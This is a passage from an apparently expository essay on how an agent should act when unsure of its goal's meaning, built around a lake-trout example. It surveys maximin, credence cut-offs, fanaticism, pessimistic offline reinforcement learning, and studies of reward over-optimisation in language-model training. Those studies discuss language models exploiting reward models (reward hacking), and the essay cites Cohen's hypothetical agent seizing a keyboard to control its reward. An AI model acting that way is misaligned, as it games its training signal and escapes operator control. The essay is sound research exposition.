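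They add a second thought experiment to account for the disruption that change can cause. A poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a safe gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to keep intelligence at the old level, which suggests that higher intelligence would have been an improvement even before the poisoning.

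The lake version is less decisive. Suppose a drought kills a thousand trout and the agent replaces them by opening the gate. When the rain returns and numbers start to rise above their old level, someone who accepts A would be glad to let them, but someone who accepts C might well want to remove the newcomers. The thought experiment can expose an unreasoned attachment to the present number, but it can't settle a disagreement about which fish matter.

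### When inaction is dangerous

Stopping is sometimes the worst thing an agent can do. A car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash, and a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation leaves the patient with an open wound. Krakovna and colleagues point out a less obvious problem with penalties that compare an agent's effects with those of doing nothing. If a car on a winding road would crash whenever its driving program did nothing, such a penalty would not discourage the program from spilling a passenger's coffee, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

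The agreement rule has the same weakness. Suppose the lake is running out of oxygen and waiting would kill five hundred native trout that hatched there, while either of the other actions would prevent this and keep its original scores. Waiting now scores −5 under A, B and C. Opening the gate scores −4 under C, which is better than waiting, so C no longer vetoes it. The worse default has made the rule more permissive, so the agent may open the gate or clean the gravel bed, and the rule does not rank one above the other.

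Inaction can also allow harm that the agent's task gives it no reason to prevent. An agent that leaves the sushi on the belt would still leave it there if the fish had gone bad, unless its reward took account of the person's health. Its penalty measures only the changes the agent makes, so it doesn't count harm the agent could have stopped.

A designer could replace inaction with a safer fallback, such as following the road or closing the wound. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this for the car, but note that it is hard to define a fallback that works for every task. The designer has to know what the task is for, and different readings of an ambiguous goal may imply different purposes.

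### The cost of delay

A default that harms nobody today can still lose a great deal of value if it lasts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that slow technological progress prevents an enormous number of future lives from being lived. But he also argued that safety can matter more than speed. If humanity could have a billion good years ahead of it, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of that value, while a one-percentage-point risk of extinction would lose a hundredth of its expected value. Lowering the risk by one point would then be worth a delay of about ten million years.

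Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive, and gets a very different result. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without treatment. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it goes well. Building it at once raises life expectancy when

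(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it and s the rate at which the risk declines, his model recommends launching as soon as

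risk ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and an initial risk of 50 per cent, this gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. In more detailed models, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it while researchers study the finished system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into less cooperative countries or become permanent, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

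Haggstrom's main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says he has left them for another paper, but Haggstrom thinks this choice of priorities is itself reckless. Haggstrom also expects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, but he cites no survey. Bostrom does allow for some aversion to risk and finds that it lengthens the best delay only somewhat.

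Bostrom's simplest model also has an implication that many people would find repugnant. He notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. It would then be worth killing 97 per cent of people to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. We can't explain what would be wrong with this by considering life expectancy alone.

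The case for delay also faces objections. Its supporters usually argue that lowering the risk to all future generations outweighs any loss to people now alive. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contends that this argument needs more than the utilitarian reasoning they seem to rely on. The loss from waiting therefore depends heavily on whose lives count and how.

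### What AI developers tell their models

AI companies have to decide how a model should weigh refusing a request against helping. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 on a new version of the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic describes too much caution as a risk just as real as harmfulness or dishonesty, and says that being unhelpful is never trivially "safe". Anthropic also tells the model to weigh possible harms against educational, creative, economic and other benefits.

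Some prohibitions don't depend on this weighing. Fortune gives the example that Claude must never provide meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. A model can always obey such a rule by refusing, so inaction does have special standing there. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that clear rules are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but that they also have drawbacks, so the company wants models to exercise judgment as well.

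OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, models followed users' and developers' instructions by default, unless a request fell into a category that required them to refuse or give a safer, limited answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts faithfulness to human intent first, within fixed limits, and treats people's instructions as usually the best evidence of what they value.

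A lake agent that followed Anthropic's approach could not justify waiting merely by pointing out that it had done nothing. It would have to weigh the roughly 800 extra trout against the danger to the native strain, and C would have a veto only if someone had absolutely prohibited the loss of that strain.

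## Which readings should be allowed to count?

Reading D, under which every trout counts against the goal, has a credence of only 0.001, yet it stops the agent from acting under either maximin or the agreement rule. An obvious remedy is to drop such unlikely readings before applying a cautious rule, but the designer then has to decide how unlikely a reading must be before the agent may ignore it.

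### Dropping the least likely readings

The threshold β in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is such a cut-off, since the agent plans only for the most probable models whose total exceeds it. If a maximin agent applied it to all four readings, it would choose as follows:

| β | Readings kept | Choice | Lost on average | Lost if C is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9995 | A, B, C, D | Wait | 7.78 | 1 |
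| 0.95 | A, B, C | Small step | 5.89 | 0 |
| 0.85 | A, B | Large step | 0 | 5 |

The agreement rule makes the same three choices. The cut-off ends the paralysis but undermines maximin's attraction, which was that two people who disagreed about the credences could still agree on the action. The action now depends on β and the credences, and it can change abruptly. With the original three readings and β at 0.95, C has a full veto at a credence of 0.05 and none at 0.049.

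The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the readings. Suppose β is 0.85 and the designer splits B into five versions that differ only in wording, each with a credence of about 0.08. C now ranks second, so the agent keeps it and cleans the gravel bed instead of opening the gate. With a fixed minimum credence, splitting a reading can instead remove it. If the minimum is 0.01, splitting C into eleven versions removes them all. MacAskill and colleagues raise this kind of objection to following only the moral theory one finds most probable, and the cut-off amounts to the same rule when β is low. Averaging isn't affected by splitting because the credences of the split versions add up to the original.

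Adjusting one credence can also affect readings the designer didn't mean to change. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes letting the circumstances of a decision raise or lower the credence in each ethical theory. Since credences must sum to 1, lowering one may mean raising another. If the lake lay in a nature reserve and the designer halved the weight of A and B for that reason, C's credence would rise from 0.1 to 0.18 without any new evidence for it. With β at 0.85, that would be enough for C to count again and keep the gate shut.

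A designer could instead exclude readings that differ too much from a central one. Work on robust reinforcement learning often restricts models of the world in a similar way, keeping only those within a set distance of a reference model. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) objects that this doesn't let the designer control precisely which alternatives count as plausible. At the lake, excluding readings that differ from A by more than 15 points on any action would keep C and drop D, but it would also admit a reading on which the gate scores 24. More seriously, this limit assumes that A is roughly right, and centring it on D instead would exclude A.

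### When the right reading is an unlikely one

In Cohen and Hutter's setting, a cut-off does less damage as the agent learns. They prove that if the true model is among the initial candidates, the predictions of all the models above the cut-off eventually converge on the truth, because models that keep predicting badly lose credence. But two models that agree about everything observed so far keep the same relative credence, and different readings of a goal often agree in this way. If C is right but below the cut-off, it will take evidence about what the founders wanted, rather than more counts of fish, to bring it back.

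Even with such evidence, protecting an unlikely truth requires a very low cut-off. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a set that includes every theory whose current credence is at least α. It proves that the true theory stays in this set for ever, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × (initial credence in the true theory)

Suppose more letters may turn up and the designer wants to be 99 per cent sure that the agent will never drop C if C is right. With all four readings included, C has a credence of 0.0999, so the cut-off α must be below 0.000999. D's credence is 0.001, just above that, so the agent has to keep D as well and therefore waits. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a higher cut-off might still keep C in practice. If C's initial credence were one in a million, α would have to be below one in a hundred million.

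In a post introducing Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. He expects a much lower level of pessimism, set by a parameter β, to prevent some serious failures. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a keyboard. It might seize the keyboard if it considered only the second explanation. Taking the first seriously as well gives it a reason not to, because in the worst case its reward would be low since the operators would be unhappy. A moderate β is enough here because the evidence supports both explanations well. Cohen and Hutter also guess that an agent with β at 0.99 could still outperform people at many tasks, since people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent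 certain.

### Early evidence on extreme pessimism

The worst case is sometimes a good guide. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example by Matthias Heger with two plans. Leaving aside a small reward common to both, one earns 311 points on average and 44 at worst, while the other always earns 310. Choosing the plan with the better worst case lowers the average by one point and raises the minimum by 266.

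Heger's 1994 learning method keeps the lowest estimate it has ever made of an action's value. Later good results can't raise that estimate, so one unlucky result can count against an action permanently. In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested the method on a simulated cliff where chance affected the results of the agent's moves, and found that this extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Gaskett then tried a compromise. When estimating what would follow a move, the agent gave some weight to the best next action and the rest to the worst. According to García and Fernández, with equal weights this method was still as pessimistic as Heger's, though the agent sometimes reached the goal. This may be partly because the pessimism compounds. Over ten steps, always taking the best action gets a weight of 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

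These experiments concern bad luck rather than doubt about a goal, but they show how much harm a poorly chosen level of caution can do. Heger also suggested a cut-off for outcomes, which would ignore returns whose probability falls below a set level. Later work suggests that no single level of caution suits every task. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the best fixed weight on an uncertainty penalty for each of three simulated walking robots: 0.86 for a humanoid, 0.53 for a four-legged "ant" and 0.34 for a two-legged walker. These weights did considerably better than any shared value the researchers tried. The researchers could find them by comparing the robots' rewards, but the lake agent has no agreed score to tune β against.

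### Fanaticism

If a fish counts equally under every reading, an averaging agent doesn't need a cut-off to deal with D. But a reading with high enough stakes can decide the choice even if its credence is very low. C decides it once a fish counts more than 12.8 times as much under C as under the other readings. If C's credence were one in a million, that threshold would be about 1.4 million times. D, with a credence of 0.001, would make the agent wait if each fish counted more than about 950 times as much under D as under the other readings.

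MacAskill and colleagues call this problem *fanaticism*. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, which strongly favours the lie, but has a little credence in a theory on which lying is always wrong. If he represents that theory by giving the lie a score of minus infinity, the lie's average score is also minus infinity, however small his credence in the theory.

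The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that a person should give such theories no credence, or an infinitely small one. MacAskill and colleagues reject this. A credence of zero means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind, yet Doug can easily imagine such evidence, for instance if all his intellectual peers came to accept the theory after long reflection. Ross's other suggestion was to accept the conclusion and refrain from lying. That doesn't work either, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which *failing* to save the ten people is infinitely wrong. Both options then have infinitely bad possibilities. Once infinitely good ones are included, the averages are undefined, so they can't guide his choice.

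Their main reply is that the same problem arises with ordinary facts. A person should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and whatever solves that problem will probably solve this one. They acknowledge that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution. They also suggest that the infinity may come from how Doug compares the two theories. If he assumes that a lie is equally bad under both, instead of that saving a life is equally good under both, then the infinite stakes are on the utilitarian side. Doug should be unsure which comparison is right, and the one based on lying needs only about a hundredth of his credence in the absolute rule for averaging to favour the lie.

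### Putting the readings on one scale

*Normalising* the readings means rescaling their scores by a common standard. Three standards matter here.

One standard scores the default at 0 under every reading, as the low-impact design does with shutdown. This stops a reading from dominating maximin just because all its scores are low, but it assumes that the default is a sensible neutral point and does not rescale the readings.

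A reading that is hard to satisfy can take up most of the agent's resources. Suppose the agent has 100 days to divide between work on reading A and work on reading C. Each day on A adds 1 point under A, each day on C adds 0.01 points under C, and neither kind of work adds anything under the other reading. Maximin raises the lower of the two scores until they are equal, so the agent spends about 99 days on C and one on A, for about 0.99 points under each. It gives up about 99 of the 100 points available under A, and would do so however likely or unlikely it thinks C is.

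**Equal range** scoring gives each reading's worst available action a 0 and its best a 1. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this for moral theories. In the hundred-days example, maximin would now spend 50 days on each reading. It would also avoid D's veto at the lake. The gravel bed has a minimum score of 0.2, while waiting and opening the gate each have a minimum of 0, because waiting is the worst action under A and opening the gate is the worst under C and D. But the agent is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the default under every reading, and D still counts as much as A.

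Equal range treats the stakes as equally high under every reading. MacAskill and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong if the range covers every conceivable action. In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people to live in agony to saving ten billion lives. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory that classes almost all actions as either permissible or forbidden, and lying as forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. On equal ranges, the lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so she should tell the truth even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001 per cent. The problem of fanaticism therefore arises again, even without infinite scores.

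MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give each theory's scores the same variance. A theory that treats all options as equally good has no influence on the choice, and the square root of the variance measures how far a theory is from doing that. Equalising the variance therefore gives theories of equal credence equal influence.

A designer who uses this method has to decide what counts as one option. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Counting the last option as two raises the first theory's variance to 59.2 and the second's to 66.2, so the second theory loses influence. They solve this by giving every option a size, so that the two halves of a split option together count as much as the whole, but someone still has to set the sizes.

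With the original lake scores, equal range gives the same result as variance voting: C decides the choice once its credence exceeds about 0.44. Multiplying C's scores by a thousand doesn't change that figure, so the fanaticism is gone, but neither does dividing them by a thousand, so C can overrule readings under which far more is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they use this method only where there is no fact about how the theories' stakes compare. That defence is weaker in the lake case because all the readings count fish.

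### Softer minimums and bounded scores

A *soft minimum* gives low scores extra weight without letting the lowest one decide everything. The exponential version of the smooth rule is an example, and D barely affected it when the stakes were ordinary. When the stakes are high, though, it is more prone to fanaticism than plain averaging, because it magnifies large losses exponentially. With the coefficient of aversion, k, at 0.38, the agent waits if a fish counts more than about 8 times as much under D as under the other readings. With plain averaging, the threshold is 950 times.

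A soft minimum does give some protection to a reading that is unlikely but true. If the agent's credence in C were one in a million, a soft minimum with k above about 2.3 would still keep the gate shut because of C. But an agent that cautious would refuse any action with a one-in-ten-billion chance of losing a thousand fish, no matter how many it might gain. Another suggestion is to start close to averaging and move toward maximin as the agent's resources grow. This would stop a hard-to-satisfy reading from absorbing a weak agent's effort, but D's influence would grow with the agent's power.

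*Bounded utilities* put a ceiling and a floor on every reading's scores, which rules out infinite stakes. Where the bounds are set can then change the decision. Suppose a fish counts a hundred times as much under C. An averaging agent opens the gate if scores are limited to between −10 and 10, but cleans the gravel bed if the limits are −40 and 40. Bounds also act as a hidden cut-off. Under the narrower limits, C could never keep the gate shut with a credence below about 0.26, even if losing the native strain were a catastrophe.

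MacAskill and colleagues mention two further problems with bounds. An agent close to a bound can behave bizarrely, and decisions can depend oddly on the past. For example, if A's score levelled off once a certain number of trout had ever lived in the lake, the agent would need to know how many lived there a century ago before deciding what to do for next year's trout.

### Testing readings against past cases

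A designer can also check each reading against decisions the founders made and were pleased with. Suppose the records describe five occasions when they cleaned a gravel bed and welcomed the extra trout. A, B and C all favour cleaning, and D opposes it. If each record is ten times as likely under the first three readings as under D, credence in D falls from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred million.

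This is a better reason to exclude D than that it gets in the way, and it doesn't require assuming that A is right. It also makes a cut-off more useful. Before the test, D had a credence of 0.001, so no cut-off could exclude it and still keep a version of C with a credence of one in a million. After the test, a β of 0.9999999 does both. But the test doesn't help the agent choose between A and C, because cases where A and C agree don't change their relative credence.

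The designer must choose test cases carefully. Suppose the founders, who couldn't tell the strains apart, once celebrated a delivery of hatchery trout. A strict test would count that against C, even though the celebration is weak evidence of what they would have wanted had they known the difference. The designer can avoid this mistake by using only cases on which A, B and C agree, but has to choose those three readings first.

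Past cases also can't exclude a reading that departs from A only in new situations. On one such reading, trout count as they do under A until their number passes the highest on record, and every fish beyond that counts heavily against the goal. This reading fits the founders' decisions as well as A does, much as Cohen and Hutter's imaginary model fits every observation made before the event it penalizes. It would let the agent clean gravel beds while trout numbers stayed within the recorded range, but it would veto opening the gate if that raised them above the record. To exclude it, the designer would have to give contrived readings a low credence from the start and then apply a cut-off, which would also remove the right reading if that looked contrived.

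## How much performance caution costs in experiments

Most measurements of the performance lost to caution come from reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the uncertainty is about facts, such as what an action will lead to, or about how well a learned reward matches people's judgement. None of the programs has to choose between rival translations of a goal, so we can't use their scores to estimate how much the lake agent would lose. But some of the reasons for their losses apply to the lake agent too.

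### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program learns only from records of past decisions, without trying new ones. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this suits clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where real people are part of the environment. Accurate simulations of patients or students are hard to build, and a program that experimented on real ones could harm them, especially early on. An organisation can instead collect records from its normal operations without changing how it makes decisions.

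Such records contain little information about things people rarely did. If past operators tossed a coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, only about one record in a million would match a plan that always takes the first action. Jiang and Xie describe methods that avoid this problem by estimating the value of each action in each state instead of the value of whole sequences. Even these methods need records that cover the states the new plan would reach and the actions it would take there.

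*Pessimism* here means lowering an action's estimated value in proportion to its uncertainty. Suppose every trout counts, and the lake's records show that people cleaned gravel beds 100 times, with an average gain of 2 points, and opened the gate once, with a gain of 10. An agent that trusts the averages opens the gate. A pessimistic agent might subtract 9/√n from each average, where n is the number of times people took that action. That leaves 1.1 for cleaning and 1 for the gate, so it cleans a gravel bed.

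The reason for lowering uncertain estimates, and not raising them, is that the two kinds of error do different amounts of damage. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, consider a program that picks the option with the highest estimate. If f is the true value, g the estimate and x* the best option, they prove that

shortfall ≤ min over x of [(f(x*) − f(x)) + (f(x) − g(x))] + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)]

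The first part is small if the estimate is about right for even one good option. The second is small only if the program doesn't greatly overestimate any option. A program can therefore underrate most options without harm, but badly overrating one can lead it to choose badly. Buckman and colleagues add that most real tasks have far more bad plans than good ones, and too few records to judge most of them, so a plan that looks good by mistake is probably bad.

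Buckman and colleagues' program subtracts some of the uncertainty, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how much. They write that the best setting generally lies between the extremes. But their guarantee never gets worse as the number rises, so the case for a middle setting has to rest on typical results, not the worst case.

Some programs use a simpler penalty on any departure from what people did in the records. With unlimited data, a program that penalises only uncertainty is guaranteed to find the best plan, but a program with the simpler penalty is not. The agreement rule has a similar limitation, because it keeps the gate shut until the lake agent drops reading C altogether, however much evidence the agent finds for reading A.

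### Is pessimism the best rule?

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the strongest theoretical case for pessimism. It traces a program's shortfall to two main causes besides optimisation errors. First, the records may not cover the best plan well, and no method can make up for that. Second, they may include a rarely tried, mediocre plan that happened to turn out well, which misleads the program. For example, if people tried each of a hundred actions once, the one with the best result was probably lucky.

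Pessimism removes the second cause. Exploring programs add a bonus to uncertain actions, and Jin and colleagues subtract it instead. The remaining shortfall depends only on how well the records cover the best plan, even though the program doesn't know which plan that is. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features, they prove that no method can do better in the worst case, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task. The proof assumes only that the records come from the same environment.

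Soon afterwards, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenged the conclusion that pessimism is the best choice. They study a single choice among several actions and score each action by

average past reward + α/√n

The program is pessimistic when α is negative, optimistic when α is positive, and greedy when α is zero, meaning it picks the action with the highest average. Xiao and colleagues prove that any α within a certain range, positive or negative, keeps the worst-case shortfall close to the smallest possible. The worst case depends on the action with the fewest records, and changing α can't supply the missing data.

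The rules still behave very differently in particular cases. Pessimism does well when people often took at least one good action. Optimism does well when people tried all the bad actions many times and neglected a good one, because the program then picks the neglected action. Xiao and colleagues also prove that any rule that is optimal in one environment does arbitrarily worse than the best rule in some other environment.

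The conditions that favour optimism are rarer. Suppose five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the other five have one record each. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism at least 99.6 per cent of the time. With only two actions, the formula gives 50 per cent. The formula compares upper limits on the shortfall, not the shortfalls themselves. In simulations with 100 actions, Xiao and colleagues found some cases where pessimism did best and others where optimism did.

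Xiao and colleagues then show that pessimism does come out ahead on a different test, which compares the shortfall in each environment with how hard it is to predict the best action's value from the records. When a pessimistic program misses a good action nobody had tried, this test largely discounts the loss, because the records give little basis for predicting that action's value. Much of the disagreement with Jin and colleagues is therefore about which losses should count against a rule. The lake agent's designer faces a similar question in choosing whether to measure lost value by the average over readings or by the worst reading.

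### A better lever that the agent never pulls

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, test what happens when a program doesn't use the penalty. Their simplest example is a machine with two levers. One lever pays out half the time, and the program's records contain only pulls of that lever. Ni and colleagues train a set of reward models on the records. The models make similar predictions about the familiar lever, but their predictions about the other lever are about ten times as spread out.

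If the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the program always pulls the familiar lever, however well the other pays. Without a penalty, the program tries the unfamiliar lever during the test and then settles on the better one. It does slightly worse than the penalised program when the unfamiliar lever is poor, and much better when that lever is good. For example, if the unfamiliar lever pays out 90 per cent of the time, a program that never tries it gives up an average of 40 points over 100 pulls. If it pays out 10 per cent of the time, ten trial pulls lose an average of only 4 points.

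The unpenalised program does well because it learns what it needs to know from its pulls. The lake agent doesn't learn this from counting fish, so it could make a similar gain only by asking someone or finding more of the founders' letters.

### Scores as the penalty rises

For harder tasks, Ni and colleagues built a program called Neubay. It trains 100 models of the world on the records and learns to get the best average result across simulated runs, each using one model. Without a penalty, such a program tends to overestimate values. Most simulate a few steps and then add an estimate of all later reward, which is often too high. Neubay routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps, which reduces the weight of that estimate. If later rewards lose 1 per cent of their weight at each step, the estimate has a weight of 95 per cent after 5 steps and 5 per cent after 300.

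Neubay still has one cautious rule, which ends a practice run when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. When Ni and colleagues lowered that limit to the level that 90 per cent of the records fall below, runs ended earlier and the average score on 12 datasets of simulated walking robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5. A score of 100 roughly matches an expert.

They then added a penalty for disagreement between the models. With the penalty set to 1, the program subtracts one point of reward from an action when the models disagree about it by an average amount.

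| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (D4RL, 12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking robots, narrower records (NeoRL, 9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects (Adroit, 3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (AntMaze, 4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the D4RL robots, a mild penalty made almost no difference, but the loss was about 9 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 28 per cent with a penalty of 5. In the maze, even the smallest penalty removed most of the score. These figures probably overstate the loss, because Ni and colleagues reused settings they had tuned for the program without a penalty.

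There were also some large gains that the averages don't show. On one dataset for a hopping robot, hopper-medium, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On another, which recorded random behaviour, the score rose from 24.5 to 48.2, and on a task where a robot manipulates a pen, it rose from 20.8 to 35.9. Each of these gains needed a different penalty. Ni and colleagues could identify the right penalty for each because they could test the program in the real environment, which somebody with only the records can't do.

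Programs designed to be conservative also did better overall. The best of them averaged 83.6 on the D4RL robot tasks, against Neubay's 80.1, and 73.3 on NeoRL, against Neubay's 64.7. Neubay set a new best average on 7 of 33 datasets, though only three of those improvements were statistically significant. It was among the best programs on 5 of 11 datasets that recorded poor behaviour, 5 of 7 that recorded middling but fairly varied behaviour, and only 3 of 15 that recorded middling behaviour with little variety.

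The loss from one penalty doesn't show how much caution reduces performance in general, because how a program applies caution can matter as much as how cautious it is. Adding a penalty to Neubay made it much worse in the mazes, yet the best conservative program that also learns a model of the world averaged 64.9 over all six maze datasets, against 28.8 for Neubay.

A penalty keeps a program close to what people did in the records, so the value it loses depends on how well those people acted. The loss is small if they did well and large if they acted at random. The agreement rule's losses depend in the same way on how good its default is.

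A high score at release may also matter less for a program that will keep learning. In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that caution then gives up possible gains. If early training makes an action very unlikely, the program may rarely try it again, and further training can narrow its behaviour even more. They recommend training the program to remember what happens, explore uncertain actions and correct its own mistakes, and add that it can still avoid risk while it learns. For an agent with an ambiguous goal, the equivalent would be to keep considering several readings of the goal and avoid actions it could not undo if later advice called for it.

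### Cautious reward models for language models

Developers training language models face a problem closer to the lake agent's, because the reward itself is uncertain. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and it may overrate some new answers. If it does, the language model's score rises while its answers get worse.

Developers usually limit this with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) made the reward model itself pessimistic. They repeatedly had it pick the best of 64 sampled answers, then trained it to lower its scores for those picks, relative to ordinary answers, as far as people's recorded choices allowed. They used it to train a small language model to summarise posts, and a larger model judged how often the summaries were better than ones written by people.

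| Reward model | Win rate with the drift penalty | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

With neither safeguard, the language model learned to write very poor summaries. Either safeguard alone improved them greatly, bringing the win rate to about 40 per cent, but using both lowered it to 36. Xu and colleagues also found that with the pessimistic reward model, the language model could drift much further from its original behaviour without the usual loss of quality. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the gap between the two single-safeguard win rates, 40.2 and 40.8 per cent, is too small to show which safeguard is better.

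The lake agent could similarly apply caution twice, for example by using maximin over readings whose scores a designer had already adjusted to magnify losses. If the designer had set that adjustment correctly, the extra caution would only lose more value.

Combining several reward models doesn't always keep a language model from exploiting them. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two cautious rules for combining scores from groups of four reward models. One rule took the lowest score, and the other took the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A larger reward model stood in for human judges. Under both rules, the language model's combined score kept rising while its score from the larger model eventually fell.

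Dai and colleagues attribute this to answers unlike the reward models' training data. On pairs of answers that resembled that data, a reward model agreed with the larger model 75.91 per cent of the time. When a pair contained an answer with at least one word or word fragment that the training data didn't support, agreement fell to 58.10 per cent, not much better than chance. All four models may overrate the same unfamiliar answers, in which case even the lowest score is too high.

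Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors limit such a group. If each of J judges has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the group's average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges' scores leaves 62.5 per cent of a single judge's error variance, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50 per cent. Comparing the scores doesn't reveal the error the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores match, and even the lowest is too high by that amount.

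The danger grows as a program considers more candidates. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on how much the group is likely to overrate the winner among K candidates, and this limit grows with the square root of log K. Raising K from 16 to 128 therefore raises the limit by about a third.

The point about shared errors applies to readings of a goal more directly than the scores do. Readings A, B and C all leave out otters, so their agreement about an action is no evidence that it is safe for otters.

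Small groups of reward models also cause problems for rules that penalise variation. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimate from five reward models has a typical error of about 71 per cent. Taking the minimum avoids estimating the variance but discards every score except the lowest. They also note that if one number controls both kinds of caution, the cautious rules give nearly the same results as the mean when the drift penalty is strong. That fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a pessimistic reward model added nothing useful when the drift penalty was already in place.

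Dai and colleagues' own method is more selective. It gives the lowest possible value to any word or word fragment that the reward model's training data doesn't support, and leaves the other values unchanged. In their experiments, the larger model's ratings kept improving throughout training and ended higher than under the other methods they tested. This suggests that a program loses less if it is cautious only where the training data offers no support. The lake agent could likewise reserve its cautious rule for actions unlike any the founders approved. It could then clean gravel beds freely, but the rule would still apply to opening the gate.

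### Can cautious training make later cheating worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, make the more surprising claim that caution in early training can increase the damage done by later training. They trained three versions of a language model on another AI model's preferences between answers, keeping the more cautious versions closer to the model's original behaviour. They then trained each version further on scores from three reward models and tracked how many school mathematics problems it solved. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the reward models' scores, relative to where they began, exceeded the true success rate. The total was 31.1 for the least cautious version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious.

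Three versions of one model, scored by reward models from the same family, are a very small sample. Even if the setting had no effect, the damage would rise with caution one time in six by chance. The setting also controls a second penalty during the later training, so either the early or the later training could have caused the result.

The measure may be unstable because it divides each score by its starting value. For the least cautious version, the difference between the two scores reached about minus three million at one point, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero. The measure then ignores all negative differences, including that one.

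The proposed explanation is also weak. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that cautious training narrows the range of a model's answers and moves them away from the reward models' training data, which makes errors easier to exploit. But variety was almost the same in all three versions, at about 0.81 to 0.82 on their scale, and it rose slightly in the most cautious version during the later training. That version's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data. In an appendix proof, they conclude that more caution should increase variety or leave it unchanged, which contradicts the claim the proof is meant to support.

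One figure that does fit the explanation is the average disagreement among the reward models, which rose from 1.80 for the least cautious version to 2.09 for the most cautious. This makes the explanation worth testing with more models and settings, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend, but it isn't yet a good reason to train models less cautiously.

### Limits and guaranteed baselines

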